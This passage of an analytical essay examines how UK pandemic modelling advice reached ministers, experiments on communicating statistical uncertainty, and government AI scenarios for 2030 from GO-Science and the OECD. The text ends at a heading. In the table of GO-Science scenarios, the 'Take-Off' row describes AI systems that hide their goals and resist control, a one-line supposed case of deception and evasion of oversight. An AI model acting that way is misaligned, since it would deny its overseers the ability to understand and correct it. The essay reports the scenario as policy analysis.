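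Some omissions came from the models themselves. According to Woolhouse, SPI-M-O's core models did not explicitly represent care homes or hospitals early in the pandemic, because researchers had built them for influenza, which spreads heavily in schools. Adding care homes would have been difficult without data on how fast the virus spread inside them. Claire Craig, a former director of the Government Office for Science, told McCabe and Donnelly that the available evidence is like lamp-posts, which light some patches of ground and leave others dark.

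Later, officials swamped the modellers on SPI-M-O with requests for "very different and specific scenarios", as Patrick Vallance put it. Departments also went straight to SAGE's subgroups instead of using the official channel. Catherine Noakes, an engineer who chaired one subgroup, recalled Cabinet Office requests with "almost impossible timescales". Chris Whitty thought that scientists and policymakers should have sorted the requests together from early on.

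Officials set up a better process in the summer of 2020, and the head of the Cabinet Office's COVID-19 taskforce began attending SAGE and SPI-M-O meetings that December. Matt Keeling, a modeller at Warwick, said good dialogue with policymakers first began in early 2021. By then SPI-M-O had gathered that ministers mainly wanted to avoid another major surge over the next six months. The modellers could therefore give usable advice, which was to lift restrictions slowly and one at a time, so that data on each step could inform the next.

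McCabe and Donnelly's survey seems to contradict the complaints about commissioning, but both can be true, because an official can specify a scenario without explaining what the government is trying to achieve. Of the respondents, 85% said that discussions with decision-makers had at least sometimes influenced which scenarios they modelled, and 82% called the range of scenarios reasonably or very broad. But they answered in early 2021, when communication was at its best, and many were judging a range they had helped to choose. Many also said that the discussions went through SPI-M-O's secretariat and that more information flowed from modellers to decision-makers than the other way.

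### The case for one agreed view

SAGE adopted its consensus procedure after Deirdre Hine's 2010 review of the swine flu response, which recommended giving ministers "a unified, rounded statement of scientific advice". Angela McLean, Medley's co-chair, said a consensus was not a compromise. Whitty thought SAGE should report a consensus only where scientists agreed, and otherwise give a central view and the spread of opinion around it.

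According to a submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the procedure did not require anyone to suppress dissent, and many SAGE participants described robust debate. This does not address Woolhouse's worry, which was about what ministers read afterwards. A SAGE participant also said in a statement to the Inquiry that SPI-M-O had often settled modelling positions before SAGE discussed them.

Woolhouse agreed that he was "most sensitive" to minority views going unheard because they were often his own. In 2020 he had proposed "cocooning", which meant reducing infections generally while taking extra steps, such as testing, to stop carers infecting frail and elderly people. SAGE rejected protecting people by age group because it judged that infections would spread from younger to older people and that an unchecked epidemic among the young could overwhelm the NHS.

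Woolhouse believed SAGE was responding to the Great Barrington Declaration, an open letter calling for people at low risk to resume normal life, and not to his own plan, which did not involve letting the virus spread. He was not at the meeting and had to work out from the minutes which proposal SAGE had rejected. Even if SAGE had good reasons, its minutes were a poor guide for ministers if a member of its own modelling group had to guess what they meant.

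The agreed text could also understate the concern of those who had agreed it. Medley said it was clear to the modellers by the end of February 2020 that the epidemic would overwhelm the NHS. The minutes of SAGE's meeting on 25 February record only a need for some reasonable worst-case planning. The inquiry's counsel, Andrew O'Connor, asked Medley why they had not "just [said] so". Medley said the inquiry should ask whoever wrote the minutes.

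Consensus could be wrong as well as bland. *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, a paper by modellers who advised SPI-M-O, says SAGE's consensus in March 2020 was that the doubling time was about five to six days. At SPI-M-O's meeting on 20 March, two separate analyses of English or UK data put it at about three days. The paper says estimates from the best-established groups and most prestigious journals had dominated discussion until then. Leon Danon, a SPI-M-O member from Bristol, made a similar complaint about the dominance of Imperial and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine.

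Ferguson's later estimate fell between the two. A fair summary at the time would have been "three to six days, low confidence", which would have warned ministers that they might have much less time than they thought.

### Confidence ratings

Whitty regretted that SAGE's minutes only occasionally included confidence ratings. Such ratings help only if it is clear what they refer to. At a COBR meeting on 29 January 2020, Whitty told ministers that the reasonable worst case had a 10% likelihood, and the minutes noted that SAGE had not agreed the figure.

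Woolhouse said he didn't know where the 10% came from. He thought a pandemic of some kind was "far more likely" than that, but Whitty had been talking about the worst case, a much narrower event. A minister could easily have missed the difference and left the meeting thinking there was a 10% chance of a pandemic.

Woolhouse refused to give a probability of his own, but said he was 100% confident that the government should be paying attention, whatever the odds of the worst case. That is a good reason to start preparing, since even a small chance of disaster can justify the cost. But it doesn't help a minister decide how much to spend, and O'Connor pointed out that how seriously people take a risk depends partly on how likely they think it is.

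Hallett thought that recording every variant of opinion would have taken too long. But the Scottish and Welsh advisory groups said when their members disagreed, so a short note of disagreement seems practical. Hallett also wants advisers to give ministers confidence levels and a range of options. The range of options would do more to meet Woolhouse's objection, because marking advice to lock down "low confidence" still leaves ministers with only one option.

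### What ministers made of the graphs

Vallance's 2020 diary describes Boris Johnson as "bamboozled" by the modelling and evidence on schools in May and almost unable to understand relative and absolute risk in June. Helen MacNamara, then deputy cabinet secretary, said many ministers lacked confidence with technical material. Vallance told the inquiry he did not think Johnson's difficulties were unique.

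Keeling put some of the blame on politicians, who often asked questions that no model could answer, and some on modellers, who found it hard to explain the uncertainties. SPI-M-O wrote explanatory papers and lent two members part-time to the taskforce. According to Hadley and colleagues, its secretariat also agreed the headings of its slides with Cabinet Office officials and tested whether someone who read only the headings would understand the message.

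That test made sense because officials would have to explain the slides to other officials. But a heading rarely has room to state the range, or the condition that makes a scenario different from a forecast.

*Visual preferences for communicating modelling* (Hadley, Rich and colleagues, 2025) reports what the same 27 people said about graphs. Interviewees in the UK and Uganda said that policymakers grasped doubling times much more easily than R, because they did not first have to learn what a value above or below 1 meant. This seems to conflict with Vallance's note that Johnson "just couldn't get" doubling times, but Johnson could have struggled with them even if policymakers generally found them easier than R.

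Modellers in different countries tried different ways of showing uncertainty:

| Place | What modellers showed | What interviewees said about it |
|---|---|---|
| France | One team left out the central estimate | It wanted officials to look at the range |
| New Zealand | 10 to 15 sample curves from within the range | This showed variation better than a single curve |
| Australia | Sample curves, plus the chance of passing a hospital threshold | Officials learned to see when a week's forecast was very uncertain |
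| Hong Kong | Wide intervals | Officials found them confusing and asked for estimates they could act on |
| South Korea | Several estimates during Delta, then one best estimate during Omicron | Officials had asked, "We are going up or going down?" |

South Korea is an exception to the advice against central estimates, because its officials could not tell even the direction of the epidemic from several curves. The Australian method is more useful to officials than a single line or a wide band, because it answers a practical question such as whether intensive care will fill up. But these are reports of what people found helpful, and people can misread a graph they like.

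Hadley's team asked many of the interviewees to name their biggest mistake. Their answers included letting policymakers express more certainty than the models supported, using worst-case scenarios in public to justify decisions, relying on a single model and being too pessimistic. One person instead regretted "downplaying models' predictions".

### Advice without an answer

British advisers rarely learned what happened to their work. James Rubin, who co-chaired SAGE's behavioural science group, said its advice seemed to "disappear into a black hole". His fellow co-chair, Lucy Yardley, said that working out which decisions the advice had affected was almost entirely guesswork. Vallance conceded that he and Whitty could have been better at telling the subgroups how their work had been used.

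Their silence was meant to keep ministers' preferences from influencing the science. *Bespoke science*, a 2025 paper on advisory committees, criticises SAGE because Downing Street staff regularly attended from 20 February 2020, which raised the question of whether the government was shaping the advice it received. Some of the scientists who answered McCabe and Donnelly wanted more contact and suggested that decision-makers attend to hear the nuances of the debate.

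SAGE's rules offered a way to reconcile these aims. Government observers could ask questions but otherwise took no part in the debate. Because they attended, they could also correct misleading minutes, though Hallett was not sure that they generally felt able to. Written feedback after each decision would have shown advisers how officials had used their work without giving officials more influence over the next meeting.

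Ministers generally did not question the scientists directly and relied on the chief advisers for explanations. Ministers in Northern Ireland did not receive the minutes of the local advisory group, and Hallett found no evidence that they had asked for them.

Johnson did look for other opinions. On 20 September 2020 he held a "challenge" meeting with Anders Tegnell, Sweden's state epidemiologist, and scientists who disagreed with SAGE's approach, including Carl Heneghan. Heneghan kept talking to Johnson and his advisers until 1 November, the day before he published his criticism of the 4,000-deaths-a-day slide.

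Hallett cites the meeting as evidence that decision-makers sought alternative views. It probably exposed Johnson to arguments that SAGE's minutes left out, but it also left him to decide which expert to believe. Jonathan Van-Tam later cited this problem to the inquiry in defence of consensus. It would have been more useful for critics to question the modellers about a particular projection while officials listened. Heneghan's criticism of the slide was effective because it tested a specific curve against the number of deaths.

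### The missing economic half

SAGE and SPI-M-O did not advise on the economy, and no equivalent group did. The idea of an economic version of SAGE came up in June 2020, but neither the Treasury nor the Cabinet Office developed it into a proposal, on the assumption that the Treasury already had the expertise. Johnson received regular briefings with economic data from that month, but he still had no estimate of what a lockdown would cost.

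Clare Lombardelli, then the Treasury's chief economic adviser and now a member of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, said the Treasury modelled individual measures, such as the effect of school closures on parents' work, but could not do the same for a whole lockdown because there were too many unknowns. It also could not identify a suitable counterfactual, since an economy with no lockdown would still have had an epidemic.

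Estimating how much output would have fallen without a lockdown is difficult. Suppose, with invented figures, that output falls by 20% during a lockdown. If fear of infection alone would have cut output by 5%, the lockdown caused 15 percentage points of the fall, but if fear would have cut it by 15%, the lockdown caused only 5. An honest estimate would have been a range of 5 to 15 points, with an explanation that it depended on the effect of fear. That would still have been useful to a minister choosing between packages of restrictions.

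The Treasury was cautious about numbers but not about its conclusions. In September 2020 a briefing paper for the Chancellor called a short "circuit breaker" lockdown "catastrophic" and advised him to "push back strongly". The paper did not analyse the economic effects of letting infections rise instead.

Dominic Cummings, Johnson's adviser until November 2020, said that the Treasury "could not and would not" do a full cost-benefit analysis. Cummings fell out with many of the people he describes, but Ben Warner, another adviser, also said that economic modelling was the biggest thing missing in the pandemic. The best evidence that such analysis was lacking is a note Johnson wrote in October 2020: "Please can I see some SERIOUS economic analysis."

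Lombardelli's argument about unknowns is a strong objection to a forecast but a weaker one to scenarios, which state their assumptions and do not need to predict people's behaviour. The Bank of England was too uncertain about the energy shock of April 2026 to choose a central forecast, so it used scenarios. But it could learn from earlier energy shocks, whereas the Treasury had no recent experience of a lockdown. Hallett also noted that the Treasury called human behaviour a huge obstacle but never consulted SAGE's behavioural scientists. The Treasury has since conceded that it should have used outside experts more.

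Lombardelli thought that a single model of the epidemic and the economy would be unworkable. Hallett heard evidence that one was possible and wants the government to develop it. In Hadley and colleagues' interviews, modellers in New Zealand, Australia, Canada and Peru said they had evaluated health or economic trade-offs. New Zealand kept economic modelling in its Treasury and linked it informally to the epidemiologists' work, which seems easier than building a single model. Hadley and colleagues did not assess the quality of any of this work.

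The Treasury did use one epidemic model. In January 2021 departments received a simplified "toy model", meant to teach officials how infections spread and help them ask SPI-M-O better questions. The Treasury modified its copy, and McLean and Warner objected to the changes and to the possibility that officials would use the model to make decisions. McLean had already found "very substantial flaws" in another Treasury model, and said she had no confidence in the department's "ability to hack a simple, sensible model".

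Hallett reports the criticism without a reply from the Treasury. She doesn't describe the Treasury's changes or say that any decision relied on the altered version. The dispute therefore shows how little the government's scientists trusted the Treasury's modelling, but not whether the toy model did any harm.

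## Experiments on how people respond to numbers with stated uncertainty

When modellers and central bankers present a number without its uncertainty, they are guessing how readers would react to that uncertainty, and researchers can test such guesses in experiments. The Reserve Bank of Australia's board, for example, said little about the uncertainty around its 2024 date because it feared making its message less clear.

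Officials often fear that admitting uncertainty will reduce trust. Researchers can test this by surveying people once, right after they read the number. Critics reply that hiding uncertainty reduces trust more when the number turns out to be wrong. To test that, researchers have to survey the same people again after the number turns out to be wrong, which few have done.

### Ranges and vague words

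*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known evidence on how much trust people immediately lose in a number when its uncertainty is stated. It reports four online experiments with 4,249 people in total, followed by a fifth on the BBC News website.

In their first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a statement that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone then rated the number and the people who produced it on scales from 1 to 7.

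Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, made the same comparison with COVID-19 figures in the spring of 2020. In 12 countries, 10,519 people read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care, and some also saw a range of 10% to 34%. In a separate UK study, 2,309 people read about daily deaths. Half of the texts gave an estimate for the past week, and half gave an Imperial College London forecast of 591 deaths a day for the coming week, with a range of 371 to 1,081.

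| Average trust, from 1 to 7 | Number alone | With a range | With a vague statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate in the first experiment by van der Bles and colleagues | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Writers of that report | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |
| Hospital figure, 12 countries (Kerr and colleagues) | 4.28 | 4.13 | 4.02 |
| People who produced the hospital figure | 4.67 | 4.61 | 4.55 |
| Daily deaths, UK (Kerr and colleagues) | 4.12 | 4.23 | 3.76 |

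Ranges reduce trust very little, and less than vague statements of uncertainty do. Across four online experiments, van der Bles and colleagues found that a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), while a vague statement lowered it by 0.55. Trust in the people behind the number fell by 0.03 and 0.21 respectively. One of the experiments used figures for migration from the EU. People hostile to immigration already trusted those figures less, but a range did not lower their trust any more than it lowered other people's.

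People have reason to trust a number less after reading that it "could be somewhat higher or lower", since the statement doesn't indicate by how much. Hallett proposed that SAGE's minutes should state the group's confidence. "Low confidence" alone is closer to that vague statement than to a numerical range, so it would be sensible to print a range beside it.

A weaker hedge, "an estimated 116,000", did not make people think the number was more uncertain than "116,000" did. On the BBC site, 1,531 readers answered questions about a story on the unemployment rate. Adding the range "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)" made the figure seem slightly more uncertain but did not change readers' trust in it or in the statisticians.

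When van der Bles and colleagues reported a fall in unemployment only as "between 17,000 and 215,000", trust in the figure was about a third of a standard deviation lower than when they gave only the central estimate of 116,000. Giving the range alongside the central estimate did not lower trust in this way. The French modellers who left out their central estimate might have lost some public trust for the same reason.

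Another possible reason that ranges reduce trust so little is that people don't take them in. In Kerr's UK study, people who saw the range of 371 to 1,081 deaths rated the forecast no more uncertain than people who saw only 591. Van der Bles and colleagues also halved and doubled the width of a range without changing how uncertain people thought the number was.

The averages may also hide opposite reactions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, describes studies of environmental health risks in which 25–49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. A minority that size could matter to a government that needs nearly everyone to comply.

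Kerr and colleagues describe a study, apparently by Kreps and Kriner (2020), in which people who saw projected COVID-19 deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single figure. The study concluded that ranges may be "more intellectually honest" but erode public confidence. Kerr and colleagues found no such effect with a very similar forecast, perhaps because they asked about the people who produced the number rather than about scientists in general.

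### What people read off a chart

Probability words are an alternative to ranges, but van der Bles and colleagues note that people differ considerably in what they take "likely" to mean. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change tries to solve this by defining the words in advance, so that "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. SPI-M-O did the same. Readers who don't have the scale in front of them still have to guess what the words mean.

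Charts can show probabilities directly. In the first part of *Anchors aweigh?*, McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026) showed invented inflation forecasts to 300 members of the UK public and 75 experts, such as central bank staff, economics PhD students and financial journalists. Each person saw five charts in different formats. The public rated a plain line easiest to understand, at 4.9 out of 7, followed by the fan chart at 4.1.

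But the line misled many of them. Half of the public correctly said they could not tell how uncertain the forecast was, while the other half thought it showed little uncertainty. More than three-quarters gave a probability that inflation would fall within a given range, although a line gives no information about this.

When shown a fan chart, 50% of the public and about 80% of the experts gave the right probability, but only 17% of the public did when shown a plain band covering 99% of outcomes. A speedometer-style dial scored slightly better than the fan chart on a combined measure of accuracy, but both groups liked the dial least. Dot plots like the Federal Reserve's did badly, and many people mistook close agreement between forecasters for a small chance of being wrong.

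These results counter part of Bernanke's case against fan charts, because the public can read the charts reasonably well, at least when researchers explain what the shading means and pay for correct answers. The experiment does not address his complaint that hardly anyone looks at the charts. McMahon and colleagues, one of whom works at the Bank of England, also did not test scenarios, so their study cannot show whether the Bank was right to rely on scenarios in April 2026.

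Making the text around the numbers easier to read may help readers as much as changing the chart. The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that began as a UK government unit, tested four versions of the Bank's quarterly report with members of the public. A "Relatable Summary", which reorganised the information, worked best. The team was trying to improve understanding of the report in general, not of its uncertainty.

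### When the number fails

*Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, by Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, reports an experiment with 2,165 UK residents in December 2020, as Britain was starting to vaccinate against COVID-19. Participants imagined being offered a vaccine and read the manufacturer's estimate of either its effectiveness or its risk of serious side effects. Within each group, some saw a single figure, some saw a figure with a range, and some saw a figure with a range and an explanation of why nobody could be exact.

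At this stage the range did not reduce willingness to have the vaccine. The only negative effect was that people who read the explained range for side effects rated the vaccine slightly less safe, by 0.16 points on a seven-point scale. Stedtnitz and colleagues report a similar result from Daoust and Bastien (2021), who drew ranges around projected COVID-19 deaths and found no effect on trust in the statistics or support for public health measures.

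After answering some questions about themselves, the participants read an update based on a few months of use, in which the vaccine had done worse than estimated, at the bad end of the range that some of them had seen. Those who had seen a range for effectiveness were now more willing to be vaccinated than those who had seen a single figure. The difference was similar for side effects but not quite statistically significant.

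This modestly supports the idea that admitting doubt early softens bad news later. The bad news lowered willingness by only 0.14 points on average. The range also did little to protect people's opinion of the vaccine. The reported risk of side effects had risen from 2 to 6 in 10,000, yet 36% of the people who had seen the 2 without a range called the update "as expected".

McMahon and colleagues ran a similar experiment on inflation in the second part of their study. They report 1,600 participants in one place, but elsewhere they report 1,600 observations, two from each person, which would mean about 800 people. Each person saw 12 years of made-up inflation data and predicted the next three years. They then saw a central bank's forecast, as either a line or a fan chart, and could revise their prediction. After learning that inflation in the first of the three years had missed the forecast,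 they could revise again. Finally, they saw a new forecast.

McMahon and colleagues found that before people saw the bank's forecast, 65% of their predictions for the last year were within half a percentage point of the bank's. The share rose to 90% after they saw the forecast, fell back to 65% after the miss and recovered to 84% after the new forecast.

The fan chart's effect depended on whether the bank's forecast miss was what McMahon and colleagues call "lucky" or "unlucky". Suppose the bank expects inflation to fall from 4% to 2% over the period. If inflation is 3% in the first year, the miss is lucky because, although the bank was wrong, inflation is moving towards its final forecast. If inflation is 5%, the miss is unlucky because the final forecast looks much less believable.

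| When people made their prediction | Compared with people who saw a line, fan chart readers were |
|---|---|
| After the first forecast | 0.03 points further from the bank's forecast |
| After a lucky miss | 0.03 points further |
| After an unlucky miss | 0.05 points closer |
| After a large unlucky miss | 0.12 points closer |
| After a large unlucky miss upwards | 0.25 points closer |
| After the new forecast | Not significantly different |

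McMahon and colleagues compare the fan chart to an insurance policy, and a rough calculation shows when it would be worth using. Suppose one miss in five is of the worst kind, large, unlucky and upwards. The fan chart lowers confidence by 0.03 points before every miss and by another 0.03 after the other four, a little over 0.05 per miss on average. After the fifth, it prevents a loss of 0.25, or 0.05 per miss on average, so the losses and gains roughly cancel out. If one large loss of confidence does more harm than several small ones, which seems likely, the chart would be worth using even if the worst misses were somewhat rarer.

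However, these people were right to keep believing the bank, because the researchers had programmed its forecasts to be the best possible and each miss was bad luck. The Bank of England's misses in 2021 and 2022 were mostly in one direction, and a household that stayed close to its forecasts would have been wrong for more than a year. A fan chart that preserved people's confidence during that period would have harmed their budgets, even though it would have helped the Bank's reputation.

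People learned less about uncertainty from the fan chart. McMahon and colleagues asked participants for a range that would "almost certainly" contain inflation. The average answer was about one percentage point wide, but if inflation followed a bell curve, even a 90% range would be about three points wide. Seeing a fan chart with a 90% band widened people's ranges by only about 0.12 points. The payment rules may partly explain this, because narrower ranges earned more if they were right.

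A survey experiment with Canadian households also suggests that people learn little from a stated range. Kostyshyna and Petersen (2025), in *The Effect of Inflation Uncertainty on Household Expectations and Spending*, found that giving people inflation statistics lowered their inflation expectations and made them less uncertain. Adding the uncertainty around the statistics had no further effect on either, though people thought inflation near the stated ranges was more likely.

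This evidence gives officials little reason to fear that people will trust them less on the day they publish a numerical range. The evidence that hiding the range does more damage to trust later is weaker. It rests mainly on two experiments, in which the benefits of giving a range were mostly small and appeared only under some conditions. Neither tested what happens when the outcome falls outside a published range, which is the case forecasters should worry about most. Stedtnitz and colleagues placed their bad news just inside the range. In practice outcomes often fall outside it, as they did with IHME's later model. People might forgive such a miss less easily than a wrong single figure, because the forecaster had claimed to know how wrong the forecast could be.

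The public reacts worst to uncertainty when it comes from experts disagreeing, according to a 2020 review by Gustafson and Rice that Stedtnitz and colleagues cite. This gives some support to Jonathan Van-Tam's defence of consensus, but SAGE was advising ministers, who may react differently from the public.

### Officials as subjects

*COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts*, by Bosetti, Weber and colleagues, tested 217 policymakers, more than half of them active negotiators, at the 2015 Paris climate conference. The policymakers first gave the probability of each of four ranges of global warming by 2100: less than 2°C, 2–3°C, 3–4°C and more than 4°C. They then saw climate model projections for a particular path of emissions and gave probabilities for that path.

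About 19% of the policymakers adopted the models' figures almost exactly and 61% moved towards them, but on average they stayed closer to their own earlier beliefs than to the models. A comparison group of 140 European business students started with similar beliefs and moved further towards the models' figures. Negotiators moved less than the other policymakers.

Some of this caution may have been justified, since people who know the disputes about climate models have reason not to take a summary at face value. Negotiators may also have been reluctant to contradict their country's position. But only 18% of respondents gave probabilities that added up to 100%, and the researchers had to rescale the rest. This fits the testimony that ministers struggled with graphs, and it suggests that officials who receive probabilities may not use them as probabilities.

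Bosetti and colleagues also showed some policymakers a box covering 90% of the models' projections, and others the same box with a dot for every model. The dots brought the policymakers' answers closer to the models' projections, except for warming above 4°C. They made no difference to the students' answers, so a chart that works on a survey panel may not be the best one for officials.

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, studied whether people in government and development banks pay attention to the width of an interval. About a fifth of their 400 participants were policymakers, meaning mid-level officials, and the rest were researchers and staff of aid organisations. Participants estimated how much a programme would raise school enrolment, saw results from two invented studies and then revised their estimates.

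In theory, people should move less towards a less precise result. If their own estimate and the study's are equally uncertain, they should move halfway. The rule is:

share of the distance to move = own variance / (own variance + study's variance)

where the variance is the square of the standard deviation. If the study's standard deviation is twice as large as their own, its variance is four times as large, so they should move only a fifth of the way. Vivalt and Coville found that participants distinguished less between narrow and wide intervals than this rule requires. The estimate was noisy, however, and statistically significant in only one of three versions of the analysis. They found no significant difference between policymakers and researchers in this respect.

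The same people seemed to pay more attention to intervals when dividing money. In another part of the study, 308 of them split a small real budget between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's choice. Higher estimates for cash transfers raised the transfers' share of the budget by 7.1 percentage points. Wider intervals cut that share by 8.4 points and raised the share for research by 5.7 points. So officials may handle intervals better when choosing between options than when reporting their beliefs.

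Participants also responded more to precision when Vivalt and Coville gave them a study's size instead of the equivalent interval. This fits two other studies of officials. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021), which worked with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, found that mayors would pay to learn research results, changed their beliefs in response and valued larger studies more. Nakajima (2021) found that education officials in US states and districts also preferred larger studies, and studies from places like their own.

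A projection from a model has no sample size. Showing how many models there are and where each one falls, as Bosetti's dots did, may be the nearest equivalent. But models can share a mistake, so officials might give agreement among ten models too much weight if they treat them like ten independent studies.

None of these studies tested whether officials prefer a single figure. The best evidence on that is still testimony, such as accounts of South Korean officials asking modellers whether the epidemic was going up or down.

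### Small stakes and short experiments

Researchers mostly study the people they can reach. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026) describes an experiment based on electricity grid operators' decisions about whether to shut off the power, but its participants were members of the public. Testing the public is reasonable for comparing charts, as the paper argues, but it can't show how well a real operator would decide. The studies of officials involved climate negotiators and programme managers in calm conditions, not ministers in a crisis.

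The stakes were also small. In the first part of their study, McMahon and colleagues paid each member of the public £3 and up to £2.10 more for correct answers. A wrong forecast did not put anyone's job or family at risk. Participants in the vaccine and inflation experiments also did not have to weigh a politician's or a newspaper's attack on the number, whereas viewers of the 4,000-a-day slide did.

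Both experiments also presented the forecast and its failure in a single survey. British households lived with the Bank's inflation errors for about two years, and many may have stopped listening to the Bank. McMahon and colleagues recognise this risk, but their participants had to look at the new forecast to finish the task.

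## AI scenarios written for governments: what they claim and how they state doubt

Nobody can yet check a scenario about AI in 2030 against the outcome, so the main evidence on such scenarios is the documents themselves. Readers can assess them much as they would SPI-M-O's papers, by looking at their assumptions, whether they include any odds, and who has used the results since.

### The UK's first five futures

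The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which supports the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, drew up five AI scenarios in 2023 for Britain's AI Safety Summit that November. It had to work fast, and its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) warns that the report may have missed some evidence and that parts might soon be out of date.

The team began with five things that would matter a great deal and that nobody could predict: how capable AI would be, who would own it and have access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how countries would deal with one another. For each, the team wrote down two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gave 32 possible combinations. The team compared every outcome with every other, threw out the combinations that made no sense, and kept 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, rather than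 the five most likely.

GO-Science wrote these scenarios "policy off", meaning that the UK government does nothing new to shape AI. GO-Science called this assumption implausible. Reasonable worst-case scenarios make a similar one. The team also left out any largely benign future, because most of the experts it spoke to thought good outcomes would need government action. That makes sense for testing policies, since they can't be tested against a future without problems. But an official who reads the five troubled futures and concludes that the government must act is partly repeating an assumption built into the scenarios.

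The document is dated January 2024, but GO-Science gives its publication date as April 2025, when the evidence was about 18 months old. The Cambridge group's winter curve of October 2020 went out of date in three weeks. AI changes more slowly than an epidemic, but 18 months is still a long time in the field.

### Why GO-Science started again

In June 2026 GO-Science replaced the set of scenarios, working with the government's AI Security Institute and its technology department. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) attributes the change to faster progress, more investment and use, and a new geopolitical landscape. One indicator of AI progress comes from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a software task AI can complete on its own about half the time, judged by how long the task takes a person. That length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling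 about every three months.

The team kept its method but rewrote the evidence. It treated job losses and the use of AI as separate uncertainties, bringing the total to six, and scored each from 1 to 5. It also added a more hopeful scenario, Augmented Growth, for balance.

| Scenario | AI's abilities in 2030 | Jobs | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Losses in certain roles and sectors | Most harms contained |
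| Open Frontier | Same as Slow Burn | Considerable losses | Defences struggle against many harms |
| Augmented Growth | As good as most people at most cognitive tasks | Some losses, many new roles | Mostly secure, through international standards |
| Transformation Economy | Same as Augmented Growth | Large share of cognitive workers displaced | Systems generally safe |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Widespread losses | AI systems hide their goals and resist control |

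GO-Science put the likelihood of each scenario outside the report's scope. It argues that the uncertainty is too deep for more data or calculated probabilities to resolve. This is too strong, because more data did resolve some of the uncertainty. GO-Science redid the scenarios after three years of data had changed its view of what was plausible.

The report also contains forecasts. In its key findings, GO-Science writes that "AI capabilities will continue to increase" and that it expects a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI towards 2030. But in the Open Frontier scenario, many companies and countries compete at the frontier by 2030. GO-Science therefore seems to think this scenario less likely than some of the others, though readers have to compare the findings with the scenarios to notice. In the foreword, Angela McLean, now the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, writes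 that the scenarios "are not predictions". She co-chaired SPI-M-O when its projections carried the same kind of label, so she knows that such labels have little effect.

The "policy off" condition is also harder to apply than it sounds. In Augmented Growth, AI is mostly secure because allied countries agree on safety standards. Britain would presumably be one of those allies, so the scenario would already include a British policy.

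GO-Science reports that departments across government used the first set of scenarios to stress-test policies and that it is "in regular demand". The foreword and introduction name no department, policy or decision, and the claim comes from the office that produced the scenarios. A published departmental plan that said which scenario had changed it would be much better evidence. The National Risk Register's pandemic scenario at least gives planners a figure to prepare for (half the population falling ill), whereas a job centre cannot work out how many advisers to hire from a score of 4 out of 5 for job losses.

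According to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), GO-Science tells teams in departments to test their plans against each scenario, find where the plans fail, and work out what they would need to measure to know which future was approaching. Teams can also choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that lead there, which is called backcasting. Working out what to measure looks the most useful, because a team that did this and kept checking would soon have grounds for estimating how likely each scenario is.

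### The OECD's four trajectories

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, published its own set in February 2026. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, describe four paths:

- Progress stalls, and AI in 2030 can do roughly what it could in late 2025.
- Progress slows, and AI can do well-defined tasks that take people hours or days.
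- Progress continues, and AI can do many professional tasks on a computer that take people a month.
- Progress accelerates, and AI matches or surpasses people at most or all abilities.

The team reviewed research published up to October 2025, interviewed experts, and extended past trends to make the scenarios concrete. It then scored AI from 1 to 5 on nine abilities in each scenario, including language, creativity, memory and handling objects. Each scenario also has two variants with different mixes of abilities, such as "Forgetful AI" and "Digital Only AI". These scores are more specific than the UK's single capability score, and a department that cares mostly about robots can use just the robot scores.

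Hobbs and colleagues gave no probabilities because the experts had little confidence in their own ability to predict progress. They concluded that the evidence was too weak to rule out any of the four paths. A range that wide is hard to get wrong, as were IHME's widened intervals of April 2020. But if the experts didn't know, a narrower range would have overstated their confidence, and it is useful for ministers to hear that they shouldn't rely on a single path.

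The UK and OECD documents differ in their lowest scenarios for AI capability. In Slow Burn, the UK's lowest, AI in 2030 is still substantially more capable than in 2026, whereas the OECD's lowest is a plateau. Neither body gave probabilities, so a minister who reads both can't tell whether GO-Science thinks a plateau is nearly impossible or just not worth planning for.

They also use different trends. The OECD paper shows the length of software tasks AI can complete doubling every seven months, while GO-Science's figures imply three. A month of work is about 170 hours, nearly four doublings from 12 hours. AI would reach that length in spring 2028 at seven months per doubling, and around the start of 2027 at three. This is the easiest version of the test because it counts only software tasks and requires success only half the time, so month-long professional work in general should come later.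 But the choice of doubling time determines whether the "progress continues" scenario describes 2030 or next year. SPI-M-O's members had the same trouble in March 2020 with the epidemic's doubling time, which was measured in days.

According to a summary published with the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, the paper also "contributed empirical foresight" to the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment for governments chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Hobbs and colleagues thank the safety report's writing team for its input, and their outside experts included Bengio and a member of the AI Security Institute, which helped produce the UK scenarios. GO-Science cites the safety report. Such overlap is normal in a small field, but if all three documents agree on something, officials shouldn't count it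 as three independent opinions, just as they shouldn't with epidemic models that share a structure.

### A dated story and its model

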